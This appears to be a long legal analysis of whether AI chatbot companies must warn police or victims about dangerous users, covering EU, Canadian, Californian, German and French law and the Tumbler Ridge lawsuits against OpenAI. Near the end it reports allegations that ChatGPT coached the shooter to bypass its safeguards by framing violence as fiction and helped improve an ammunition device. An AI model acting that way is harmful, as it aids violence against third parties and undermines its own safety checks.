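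The article also specifies which police to tell. The provider must inform the member state or states concerned, meaning those where the suspected crime happened or is likely to happen, or where the suspect or victim lives or is located. If the provider can't identify the state with reasonable certainty, it must tell the police in the member state where it is established or has its legal representative, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both.

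Message C concerns both France and Germany, so a Dublin company covered by article 18 should tell the authorities in both countries. If the sender had given no hint of where she or the victim was, the company could tell the Irish police or Europol. Where the company is based matters under this rule only when it can't tell which country is concerned. It matters more for enforcement, since the Irish regulator would normally supervise a company established in Dublin.

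All of this depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The act defines hosting as storing information provided by, and at the request of, a user. The main argument against including chatbots is that people use them to get new text, which the company's model writes. On this view, any storage is incidental to the service, and the model's replies are not information provided by the user. The argument for including them is that many assistants store uploaded files and keep a history of conversations that the user can reopen, search and share.

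The second argument seems better for the purposes of article 18. Who provides the model's replies matters a great deal when somebody wants to hold a company liable for them, but article 18 concerns suspicion of a crime, and in message C the suspicion comes from words the traveller typed herself. If those words are in a saved chat history, the company is storing information she provided. She may not have explicitly asked it to store them, but people who post on a forum don't explicitly ask for storage either. The case is harder if the company deletes a temporary chat at once, or if a developer processes a message for the Dublin firm without keeping it. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, the cautious course for a company that saves chat histories is to assume that article 18 applies.

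Even then, Article 18 applies only once a company has become aware of the information, and the act forbids member states to impose a general obligation to monitor what users store. Whether an automated flag makes a company "aware" raises the same difficulty as Lior's question about when a company knows something. Article 18 also does not cover suicide where no crime is suspected, so it would not help the brother in Montreal.

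### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026, four months after the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The bill is not yet law. The House heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026), and as of 5 December it had one day of public testimony left (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Amendments will follow in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form, but the chatbot duties would start only when the cabinet brings them into force.

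Much like California's law, the bill defines a chatbot service by what the system can do. It must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which "may resemble friendship, an intimate relationship or therapeutic support". Section 7 limits the duties to regulated chatbot services, which are those with enough users and any smaller ones the cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada. The bill leaves the number of users to regulations. ChatGPT would surely exceed any sensible threshold, while a travel app might never reach it.

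The bill covers a service only if it is available on a website or app that is "publicly accessible in Canada", wherever the company has its offices. Some duties are explicitly limited to people in Canada, such as the duty of social media companies to make certain content inaccessible to them. The crisis duty has no such limit and refers only to "a user of the service". Read literally, it would protect the traveller in Marseille if she used a regulated chatbot, but courts are usually reluctant to give a statute effects abroad that Parliament did not clearly intend.

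#### What the chatbot must do

Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm to an individual. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation to direct the user to a crisis service. The service must be appropriate to the situation, available then and staffed by people the user can interact with.

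The Canadian bill would impose a stronger duty than California's SB 243. A company can satisfy SB 243 by giving a hotline number even if the line is closed for the night, but under the Canadian bill it would have to know that somebody will answer. It would also need some idea of where the user is. Canada's 988 suicide line is useless to someone calling from a French phone, so a company that gave every user that number would struggle to show that the service was "available".

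The duty fits violent users less well, because most rich countries have suicide lines but few places have a well-known line for people who are about to kill someone. A company might direct the traveller in message C to a general mental health crisis line, and that might work if she is angry and frightened by what she has written, but it would not warn the man in Berlin.

The word "interrupt" also creates a risk. A chatbot that shows a number and stops responding could leave a suicidal user alone, a failing that *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* criticises. Section 51 doesn't require this. The interruption is meant to get the user to a person, and nothing in the section prevents the chatbot from continuing afterwards and encouraging the user to call. It would help if the regulator made that clear.

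#### When companies should tell the police

Section 17 of the bill requires the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, but the bill itself doesn't order companies to report anyone. The guidelines concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. They must also set out what information to provide and how to send it.

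That standard is very low on its own, because it requires only a suspicion of a risk. But it just defines what the guidelines are about, and the Commission can limit them to much narrower circumstances, such as a named victim and a plan to act soon. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, told the Saskatchewan radio station 620 CKRM that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", and told The Logic that any government threshold would have to be set very narrowly.

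Section 17 does not require the potential victim to be in Canada, so guidelines could cover a threat against someone in Berlin. It also names the RCMP as the only recipient, so a company can send a warning without knowing whether the user is in Vancouver or Montreal. But big cities such as Montreal have their own police, and the RCMP would have to pass the warning on to them. The RCMP would have to forward a warning about a threat in Berlin to Germany, which might take too long if the threat is for that night.

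Guidelines are also not binding, because the bill lets the Commission penalise a company only for breaching the act, the regulations or one of the Commission's orders. Some people consider this too weak. In a Government of B.C. (2026) statement, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the bill a promising step but said the province would keep pressing for a national reporting threshold.

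A binding duty to report users to the police could still come later, without another vote in Parliament. Section 52 requires companies to implement "any measures" that regulations provide for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Those words look wide enough to include a report to the police. If the Commission required one, a company that failed to report would breach the regulations and could face a penalty.

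#### Counting the reports

Section 58 requires each company to submit a digital safety plan describing the criteria, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. The words "if any" mean that a company may have no such criteria, though it would have to tell the regulator so. If the company did notify the police, it must give the number of notifications, the name of each force and the circumstances.

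The company must publish the plan, but the public version must leave out the circumstances of police notifications and anything else about them that could prejudice an investigation. Readers would probably learn how many times a company contacted the police, and perhaps how many of those contacts were with foreign forces, but not what sort of messages led to them. California's annual reports will count how often companies referred users to help, and Canada's would count how often companies told the police about users, but neither count measures whether the interventions helped.

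### Would the penalties make companies report too much?

Under Bill C-34, a company could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Disobeying an order of the Commission is an offence with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of revenue.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal group campaigning against the bill, makes the main criticism in the Epoch Times. He argues that vague duties and severe penalties will lead companies to monitor and keep more conversations, and to report people to the police who were never dangerous. He says users who know this will avoid asking about crime, extremism or their own mental health. He adds that the police may receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

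Section 51 requires companies to direct the user to a crisis service, which learns nothing unless the user makes contact. Part of Neilson's argument rests on misreading the section as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, which Neilson suggests might include the RCMP. The Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, lists three special duties for chatbot companies, and reporting users to the police is not one of them.

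Defenders of the bill can also point out that its penalties don't support Neilson's argument. A company can be fined for failing to direct a suicidal user to help, but as the bill stands it can't be fined simply for not calling the police. A company that took proper care has a defence of due diligence. The Commission must take privacy and freedom of expression into account when it writes guidelines and regulations.

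Neilson has a better case on monitoring. Under section 12, nothing in the act requires a company to search proactively for "harmful content", but that term covers only seven defined categories, such as content that incites violence and content that induces a child to harm themselves. An adult's message that she wants to die falls into none of them. Section 51 still requires the chatbot to respond to that message, so something has to recognise it. The model already processes every message in order to answer it, and it could recognise a crisis without storing a record or showing the conversation to an employee. Companies may not build it that way, though, because a company that wants to prove its due diligence will want records.

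The bill also gives chatbot users less privacy protection than people who write to each other. Section 11 exempts private messaging on social media from the duties, but it doesn't mention chatbots. If the traveller sent message C to a friend through a social media app, the app's owner would have no duties under the act for that message. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warned in March, before the bill appeared, that extending the government's earlier online harms proposals to chatbots would mean dismantling privacy safeguards and would revive the fears of surveillance and rapid police reporting that had defeated a previous plan. The reply is that a chatbot can itself encourage a suicidal user, which a messaging service cannot, so it is reasonable to give its operator more responsibility.

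The criticism is strongest as a point about incentives. Bill C-34 doesn't penalise a company for reporting too many people, but a company that stays silent before a killing can expect lawsuits and public anger. This imbalance already exists without the bill, although privacy law discourages reporting. Good guidelines could reduce the imbalance by giving companies a defensible reason not to report a vague or fictional threat. Bad guidelines, or a broad regulation under section 52, would make it worse.

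A small amendment would help show which is happening. Companies would have to report how many notifications they made, but the bill doesn't require anyone to report what came of them. If the RCMP told the Commission how many led to a welfare check, an arrest or nothing, Canadians could see whether the warnings were useful. The most important parts of the scheme do not exist yet. Sookman notes that almost all the details will come from regulations, and Geist reports that one MP defended this by claiming that settling everything in the bill would have made it 1,500 pages long.

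### What the rules would do with the traveller's messages

Suppose the traveller in Marseille had typed her three messages into a large general assistant instead of the travel app, so the company could not claim an exemption based on size or purpose.

None of these laws would require the assistant to respond to message A, because the man on the beach is not the user and, as far as anyone knows, there has been no crime. Although French law requires the traveller to help him, the company has no duty under any chatbot rule to assist her.

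The laws do little more for the sender of Message B, whose brother has taken an overdose. She has not expressed any wish to harm herself, so section 51 of the Canadian bill, as worded, does not apply. California's law refers to a user who "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and a lawyer could argue that this includes reporting somebody else's overdose. Even then, the company would only have to refer her to a crisis line. Although users who report that someone else is dying have the best reason to want help and raise the fewest privacy problems, the new laws largely fail to cover them, probably because legislators were responding to cases in which the user died or killed someone.

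These laws address Message C more than the other messages. Article 18 would probably require the company to alert the French and German authorities once it was aware of the threat. If Bill C-34 were in force and applied to a Canadian abroad, the chatbot would have to direct her to a crisis service, and the guidelines might advise the company to notify the RCMP. California's SB 243 and New York's law would require nothing, because she is in neither state and threatens somebody else.

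The American laws and the Canadian crisis duty aim first to get help for the user, while the Chinese draft and Adam's Law bring in the family. Only article 18 *requires* a referral to the police, though Bill C-34 invites one. Whether any of these laws applies to a company depends first on where its service has users. Unlike the others, article 18 then sends the warning to wherever the crime, the suspect or the victim is. That makes more sense in an emergency than going by the user's location alone, since the German police can reach the man in Berlin before she does.

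## How courts decide which country's law governs a failure to help

The chatbot laws mostly specify which companies they cover. A regulator enforcing one applies only its own country's law, but a civil court may apply a foreign law. If a victim's family sues two foreign companies for staying silent, the judge must choose which country's law applies before deciding whether the companies had a duty to speak.

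Lawyers call this step choice of law. Before it, the court must establish that it has jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case. After it, if the family wins but the company's money is abroad, a foreign court may have to enforce the judgment. Each step can involve a different country. A court in Dublin could hear a claim about a killing in Berlin and decide it under German law, and the family would then have to collect from a company in San Francisco.

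Jurisdiction is often easy to establish. Under EU rules, a family can sue a European company either where it is based or where the harm occurred. An American state's courts will hear almost any claim against a company that has its headquarters there. Canadian courts look for a real and substantial connection with the province. In *Éditions Écosociété Inc. v. Banro Corp* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Ontario's courts could hear a defamation claim against a Quebec publisher, although only 93 of nearly 5,000 copies of the book had gone to Ontario bookshops. Courts in Canada and the United States may still decline a case that would be better heard elsewhere. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have already led to a dispute over where they should be heard.

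A court follows its own procedure even when it applies another country's law, as the Manitoba Law Reform Commission explains. This gives families a reason to sue in the United States, where they can demand a company's internal records and find out who saw the flagged message.

EU countries generally enforce each other's judgments. Canadian courts enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court had the kind of connection to the case that a Canadian court would need to hear it. Lexpert describes the Ontario Court of Appeal enforcing an Italian judgment against a lawyer in Toronto. California enforces most foreign awards of money but not fines, so its courts could enforce a damages award from Berlin against the California-based developer.

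### Where an omission happens

Most choice-of-law rules depend on where something happened, but it is hard to say where a failure to act happened. In message C, the traveller in Marseille says she will kill her former partner in Berlin. If a reviewer in San Francisco reads this and does nothing, the omission could be in San Francisco, where the reviewer made the decision. It could also be where help was needed, which might be Berlin, where the man could have locked his door, or Marseille, where the police could have stopped her. A third possibility is the place where the harm occurred, which is also Berlin.

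The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, faced this problem in *Distillers Co (Biochemicals) Ltd v Thompson*, a 1971 case about thalidomide. A pregnant woman had taken the drug in New South Wales, and nobody had warned her of its dangers. Lord Pearson asked where the claim had "in substance" arisen, rather than where the damage occurred. He chose New South Wales because she should have received a warning there. The case concerned jurisdiction, but the reasoning suits message C quite well, since a warning is useful only where somebody receives it.

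Companies will usually prefer the law of the place where the decision was made, since they know that law. But that rule would let a company choose its own duties by choosing where to put its review team. It also works badly when software flags a message in one country, a contractor reads it in another and a manager in a third decides not to act on it.

### The EU's rule

*Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), usually called Rome II, determines which country's law courts in every EU country except Denmark apply to non-contractual claims for harm. Under article 4, they apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the event that caused it happened elsewhere. For an injury, that is the country where the victim was hurt. The grief or lost income of relatives in another country doesn't change which law applies, because it is only an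 indirect consequence.

The chosen law settles nearly every important issue in the case, including whether there was a duty, who can be liable, whether a company answers for its employees and how much it must pay. It need not be the law of an EU country. If the traveller's brother in message B died of his overdose and the family sued the Dublin firm in Ireland, the judge would start from the law of Quebec, because Rome II treats a province with its own civil law as a separate country. An Irish company could therefore face a claim in Dublin under Quebec's duty to rescue, which Ireland has never adopted. Quebec law would also determine whether the province's Charter extends to a company in Dublin.

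Article 4 has two exceptions. The first is that if the victim and the defendant habitually reside in the same country, that country's law applies. A company's habitual residence is the place of its central administration or of the branch involved. If the man in Berlin had been visiting from Cork, Irish law would govern his claim against the Dublin deployer, but German law would still govern his claim against the San Francisco developer, and one judge might have to apply both. The second exception covers cases "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, perhaps because the parties already had a contract. This could matter to the traveller, who has an account with the Dublin firm, but her former partner has no contract with either company.

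Article 16 lets a court apply any rule of its own country that is mandatory whatever law governs the claim. If Germany passed a law of this kind requiring chatbot companies to report every credible death threat, a German court could apply it to a killing in Ontario. A French court could not use Article 16 to apply the German law, because the article covers only rules of the court's own country.

Article 17 is the companies' best argument for considering the law where they work. It requires a court judging a defendant's conduct to take account of the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the event giving rise to liability occurred, as a matter of fact and so far as appropriate. A privacy law that forbade a Dublin employee to disclose the message could count for a lot, and should count for more than the mere absence of a duty to warn in some other place, which leaves a company free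 to speak.

The regulation excludes claims for violations of privacy. If a company reports a harmless user to the police and she sues over the disclosure, each country's courts use their own rules to decide which country's law applies. This makes the choice between silence and disclosure harder, because the company can't assume that the same country's law would govern both reporting a harmless user and failing to report a dangerous one.

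If the family says the assistant helped to cause the killing, for example by feeding the traveller's anger, the claim might instead be about a defective product. EU product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product. Under Article 5 of Rome II, the law of the victim's habitual residence applies first, provided that the product was marketed there. If the travel app was never on sale in Germany, the next option is the law of the place where someone acquired it, which could be Ontario. But if the company could not reasonably have foreseen that such a product would be marketed in the country chosen, the law of the company's home country applies.

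### Canada and California

Canada's common-law provinces apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this rule in Tolofson v. Jensen (1994), in which a boy from British Columbia was in a car crash in Saskatchewan. Saskatchewan law governed the claim, including the time limit for suing, according to the court's *Case information* page. The rule is simple to apply to a car crash, where the bad driving and the injury happen in the same place. The court admitted that an act in one place with direct consequences in another raises "thorny issues", and said the consequences might then count as the wrong.

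Guillaume Laganière's *Choice of Law Issues in Tort-Based Climate Change Litigation* traces how later courts interpreted this remark. In negligence cases, they have usually applied the law of the place of injury, reasoning that carelessness is not a legal wrong until it hurts someone. When a chair made in Ontario tipped over and injured a woman in Pennsylvania, an Ontario court applied Pennsylvania law.

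The case closest to an AI company's silence is Das v. George Weston, which arose from the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh. Victims sued Loblaws, a Canadian retailer that bought clothes from a manufacturer in the building. They argued that Loblaws knew about the working conditions and carried on anyway, and that it made those decisions in Ontario. The courts nevertheless held that the wrong occurred in Bangladesh and applied Bangladeshi law. If an Ontario court applied Das to message C, it would use German law, even though the traveller comes from Ontario.

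Canadian judges have some room to depart from the place-of-the-wrong rule in international cases. In *Hanlan v. Sernesky* (1998), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld a decision to apply Ontario law where the rule would have caused an injustice. Local law also applies by default when neither side pleads foreign law because, as Laganière points out, Canadian judges don't raise it on their own initiative.

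California uses a different method. Its courts ask what each state's law is for, and whether the case engages that purpose. Canada could have followed this American approach in 1994, and McEvoy, in *Choice of Law in Torts*, recalls that many lawyers were surprised when it didn't. The Supreme Court of California's *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) sets out three steps:

1. The court asks whether the laws of the places involved differ on the point in dispute.
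2. If they do, it asks whether each place has a real interest in applying its law to this case. If only one does, there is no true conflict and its law applies.
3. If both do, the court applies the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if its law gave way. The judges do not decide which law is better.

In Kearney, brokers in Atlanta recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law allowed this, but California law required everyone's consent. The court held that setting aside California's law would harm California's interests more than setting aside Georgia's law would harm Georgia's, so it allowed the clients to seek an order against future recording. But it refused damages for past calls because a business could reasonably have relied on Georgia law while the question was open.

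Two earlier decisions discussed in Kearney are more relevant when someone has died. In Hurtado, a resident of Mexico died in a road accident in California, and the defendants were Californians. Mexican law capped the damages, but the court applied California law. It found that Mexico had no interest in applying the cap, because the cap existed to protect Mexican defendants rather than to limit what Mexican widows and orphans could recover. In Bernhard, a Nevada casino served alcohol to a drunk customer, who then injured a Californian on a California road. Nevada law protected the casino from being sued, but the court applied California law because the casino had advertised for Californian customers and knew they would drive home.

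### Criminal law and the location of silence

A criminal court applies its own country's law rather than choosing between countries' laws. A German court either applies German criminal law or has no case to try, so it only has to decide how far that law extends. The starting point is the territorial principle, under which a state punishes offences committed on its territory. Ibold's *Transnational Jurisdiction for Cybercrimes de lege lata and de lege ferenda* describes the tension between this principle and an internet without borders.

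Under section 9 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998), published in the Federal Law Gazette, an offence takes place wherever the offender acted or, in the case of an omission, "was required to act". It also takes place where the result occurs, but only if the result is an element of the offence.

This last condition matters a great deal in message C because failing to help (section 323c) and failing to report a planned murder (section 138) are both offences of pure omission, and neither requires anybody to die. The death in Berlin therefore doesn't place the reviewer's offence in Germany. A prosecutor would have to show that the reviewer was *required to act* there. Section 9 doesn't specify whether someone who should have phoned Berlin was required to act where they would have made the call or where it would have been received. The first reading seems more natural, since the caller wouldn't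 have to leave the office.

Prosecutors have two other options. The first is to charge homicide by omission. That offence requires a death, so if the death occurs in Berlin, German law applies wherever the silent person was. But section 13 limits the offence to people legally responsible for preventing the death, and reading a stranger's message probably doesn't make someone responsible. The second is section 7, which extends German law to offences abroad against German citizens if the conduct is also a crime where it happened. Staying silent generally isn't a crime in San Francisco, but it might be in Dublin, because a 1998 Irish act makes it an offence to withhold information that could help the police prevent certain serious crimes, including killings.

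Article 113-2 of the French Penal Code gives prosecutors more scope, because it treats an offence as committed in France if any one of its constituent elements occurred there. In message C, the traveller was still in Marseille when she wrote, and a call to the French police might have stopped her at the airport. A prosecutor could argue that the failure to make that call occurred in France. The companies would reply that receiving a message from Marseille is not an element of the offence and that their silence occurred in their offices. The prosecutor's argument is easier in message A, because both the man who needed help and the people who could give it were in Marseille, but the companies may have had no duty in that case.

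Even if the law extends to the office, the prosecutor needs someone to charge. In Germany, the defendant would have to be an employee. American, Canadian and Irish courts can convict companies, but California and Ontario have no failure-to-rescue offence, and an Irish court would need proof of what senior people knew. An AI company is most exposed to prosecution in France and Belgium, which have both a failure-to-rescue offence and corporate criminal liability.

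### What terms of service can change

AI companies' terms of service often contain a choice-of-law clause, in which the user agrees that the law of, say, California will govern any dispute. Such a clause matters mainly in contract disputes between the company and the user, such as an argument over a refund.

Choice-of-law clauses have limits. Under the EU's rules on contracts, a consumer keeps the mandatory protections of her home country's law if the company directed its business there. California's courts generally respect these clauses, with two exceptions, according to a legal note on the website of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. A court will not apply the chosen law if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and there was no other reasonable basis for choosing it, or if the result would offend a fundamental policy of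 a state with a materially greater interest.

For claims outside contract, article 14 of Rome II is stricter. The parties can choose a law after the damage has happened, but they can choose one in advance only if all of them are pursuing a commercial activity and have freely negotiated the agreement. A traveller who taps "accept" on holiday is not pursuing a commercial activity and has not negotiated the terms. If the assistant falsely told her that an ambulance was coming and her brother died waiting, the choice-of-law clause could not by itself decide which law governed her negligence claim in an EU court.

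The Dublin deployer and the San Francisco developer can use such a clause between themselves, for instance to choose which law decides who reimburses whom after a lawsuit. They should actually negotiate it, because if the Dublin firm just clicked through the developer's standard terms, it could later argue that the clause was not freely negotiated.

The terms do not bind the man in Berlin, who never saw them. Under Article 14, a choice of law must not prejudice third parties, and American courts also start from the rule that a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A dead user's family is in a weaker position than a stranger's family, because an estate that sues on the user's own claim may be bound by the terms the user accepted.

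A contract clause has no effect on criminal law, so two companies cannot agree that section 138 doesn't apply to their staff.

### If the man in Berlin dies

Suppose the developer's software flags message C and a reviewer in San Francisco reads it. An employee at the Dublin firm also receives an alert and opens it. Neither company tells anyone. The traveller flies to Berlin and kills her former partner, and his parents, who live in Hamburg, sue both companies.

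A German court could hear the case because the man died in Germany. It would apply German law to both companies under article 4, since he lived and died there and had no prior relationship with either company. The parents' home in Hamburg, the traveller's home in Ontario and the terms she accepted are irrelevant.

The parents could still lose under German law. A damages claim can rest on a breach of section 323c, but they would have to prove the breach, and the court might have to decide whether someone in California or Dublin was ever "required to act" in Germany, a question that also makes a prosecution difficult. Their case might be stronger if they could show that the assistant made the danger worse, because a general duty of care would then be easier to establish. Damages for bereavement are also modest in Germany, where courts often start from about €10,000 for each close relative.

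In Dublin, the parents could sue the deployer in its home court, though they would need further arguments to bring in the San Francisco developer. The judge would also apply German law, because Ireland is bound by Rome II, which is partly meant to ensure that the result doesn't depend on which EU court hears the case. The parents would need a German lawyer to give evidence about what that law requires. Under article 17, the deployer could ask the judge to take account of Irish rules on privacy and conduct. The judge could refuse to apply a foreign rule that was manifestly contrary to Irish public policy, but the deployer could hardly claim that a duty to warn of a murder met that test.

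A California court is the hardest to predict. It would have jurisdiction over the developer, which is based there, but probably not over the Dublin firm unless the firm had a relevant connection with the state. The developer might ask the court to decline the case so that the parents would have to sue in Germany. If the court kept the case, it would apply California law unless one side asked for German law and persuaded the judge, under the three steps, to apply it.

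Much would then depend on which law favoured the parents. If California recognised a duty to warn and allowed higher damages, the parents could rely on Hurtado. Germany would have no obvious reason to use its limits on liability to protect an American company from a German family, while California has an interest in deterring careless conduct within its borders, so the court would probably apply California law.

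A true conflict arises if German law imposes a duty and California law doesn't. California would have an interest in protecting its companies from liability it chose not to create, and Germany would have an interest in protecting people who live in Berlin. The parents would cite Bernhard and argue that a developer who sells worldwide must expect foreign laws to apply. But the Nevada casino in that case had advertised for the customers who drove home drunk, whereas this developer reached the traveller in France through an Irish company's app, and its only link to Germany might be the word "Berlin" in her message.

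The developer could also cite McCann v. Foster Wheeler, a 2010 case about a man who worked near asbestos in Oklahoma and fell ill decades later in California. The Supreme Court of California held that the lower court had wrongly applied California law, even though he had lived in the state for years. The decision gives more weight to the place where a company's conduct took effect than to the place where the victim later lived. The developer benefits from this only if its silence took place in San Francisco. If the silence took effect in Berlin, where the warning never arrived, McCann supports the parents.

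The developer could cite Kearney and argue that it had reasonably relied on California law and should not pay damages for conduct before any clear ruling. That argument is weaker than it was for the brokers, whose clients still got a useful remedy because the court could order the recording to stop. An order would come too late for the parents, so refusing damages would leave them with no remedy.

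## The duty to warn and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI

A federal court in San Francisco may soon have to decide whether an AI company must warn anyone about a dangerous user. Eight months before a school shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned the shooter's account but did not tell the police. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company. Both sides have to deal with a 1976 California precedent about psychotherapists.

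### Tarasoff and the states that followed it

Lior summarises the facts of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he was going to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police that they wanted him confined. The officers thought he seemed rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

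Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. Their case depended on whether any of the defendants had a special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. The therapists had no tie to Tarasoff, but they were treating Poddar, and the Supreme Court of California held that this was enough. It relied partly on older cases in which doctors had to warn others about a patient's contagious disease. The police had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so the claim against them failed.

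Under the ruling, a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if the therapist realises, or by the standards of the profession should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Psychiatrists had objected that patients would stop confiding in them, but the majority answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

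California put the duty into a statute in 1985, but narrowed it to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Poddar's doctors told only the police, which would not have been enough.

Lior counts 29 states that oblige therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to disclose a threat, and four that have neither rule. States that recognise a duty also disagree about who counts as a potential victim. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Supreme Court of Washington allowed a claim against a psychiatrist whose patient had killed a former girlfriend and her son, although the patient had never named them as targets. The Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), where a patient had told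 his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather and later did so. One reason was that state law let the psychiatrist tell the police but not the family.

An AI company that wanted to follow "the American rule" on warnings would therefore have to pick a state first.

### Liability for a careless attempt to protect someone

Plaintiffs who cannot show a special relationship may still be able to rely on negligent undertaking, the rule in *Williams* that anyone who chooses to help must do so with care.

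The Restatement (Second) of Torts extends this rule to third parties. It covers a person who provides a service to someone and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it. That person is liable for carelessness only if one of three further conditions holds:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The person had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim.
- The harm happened because the victim, or whoever was receiving the service, relied on the protection.

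Suppose the travel app answered message C with a notice that its safety team would contact the police. The traveller's sister, who shares the account, sees the notice and so doesn't call anyone. If the safety team never reads the message, the family of the man in Berlin could argue that the sister relied on the notice, though a court might object that she was neither the victim nor the customer. The family's case would be harder if the company had monitored messages without anyone outside knowing.

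### What OpenAI knew about the shooter

Jesse Van Rootselaar was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. OpenAI later said the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, which then required an immediate risk of severe physical harm. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

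On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and wounded about two dozen other people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in the local press for not telling the police about the banned account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

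The apology confirms that OpenAI said nothing, but most of what happened inside the company is still disputed. The table compares the two sides' accounts. It draws mainly on Bond's (2026) NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, on Bot Mutiny, and on a summary by the families' law firm, Edelson PC (2026).

| Point | What OpenAI admits or says | What the plaintiffs allege |
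|---|---|---|
| The first account | It banned the account and considered telling the police | Its systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| The assessment | The conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral | Its safety team found a credible threat to real people and urged leaders to tell the RCMP |
| The decision | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, took no part, and public relations was not a factor | Lehane or someone under him overruled the safety team, and Altman approved |
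| The second account | It did not know about this account until after the shooting | She continued the same conversations and the company again did nothing |
| ChatGPT's replies | ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times | Updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content |

The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but do not yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" in a statement to NPR. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. But in the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not address what the safety team recommended. That matters more to the case than which executive made the decision, because a written recommendation to call the police would be strong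 evidence that OpenAI understood the danger.

The figures for refusals and referrals show that ChatGPT often responded safely, but not how it responded the rest of the time. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones, which cited unnamed sources for one of them. According to the magazine, ChatGPT advised the shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, called a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made "super cute", and later suggested how to improve it.

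### Who is suing, and for what

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter had severely wounded, filed the first lawsuit on 9 March 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. Roya News' *Lawsuit Filed Against ChatGPT for Failing to Report Planned Crime on Platform* reports that they sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia.

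The later cases were filed in California. On 29 April, Edelson PC filed seven lawsuits in the federal court in San Francisco, including one for Maya Gebala. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued there, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Province of British Columbia sued on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

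Of the claims in the April complaints, only the claim that OpenAI was negligent in staying silent requires a duty to warn or protect. To show that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooter, the families must prove that it knew what she was going to do and gave her substantial help. For product liability, they must prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect contributed to the shooting. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI could therefore win the argument about warning the police and still face a trial over what its chatbot wrote. In Weinrib's terms, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI both of failing to rescue the victims and of helping to create the danger.

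### California or British Columbia

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in Canada. It relies on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets an American judge decline a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. The defendant must show that an adequate foreign court is available, and that the convenience of those involved and the public interest favour hearing the case there. American courts also give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's, which helps OpenAI.

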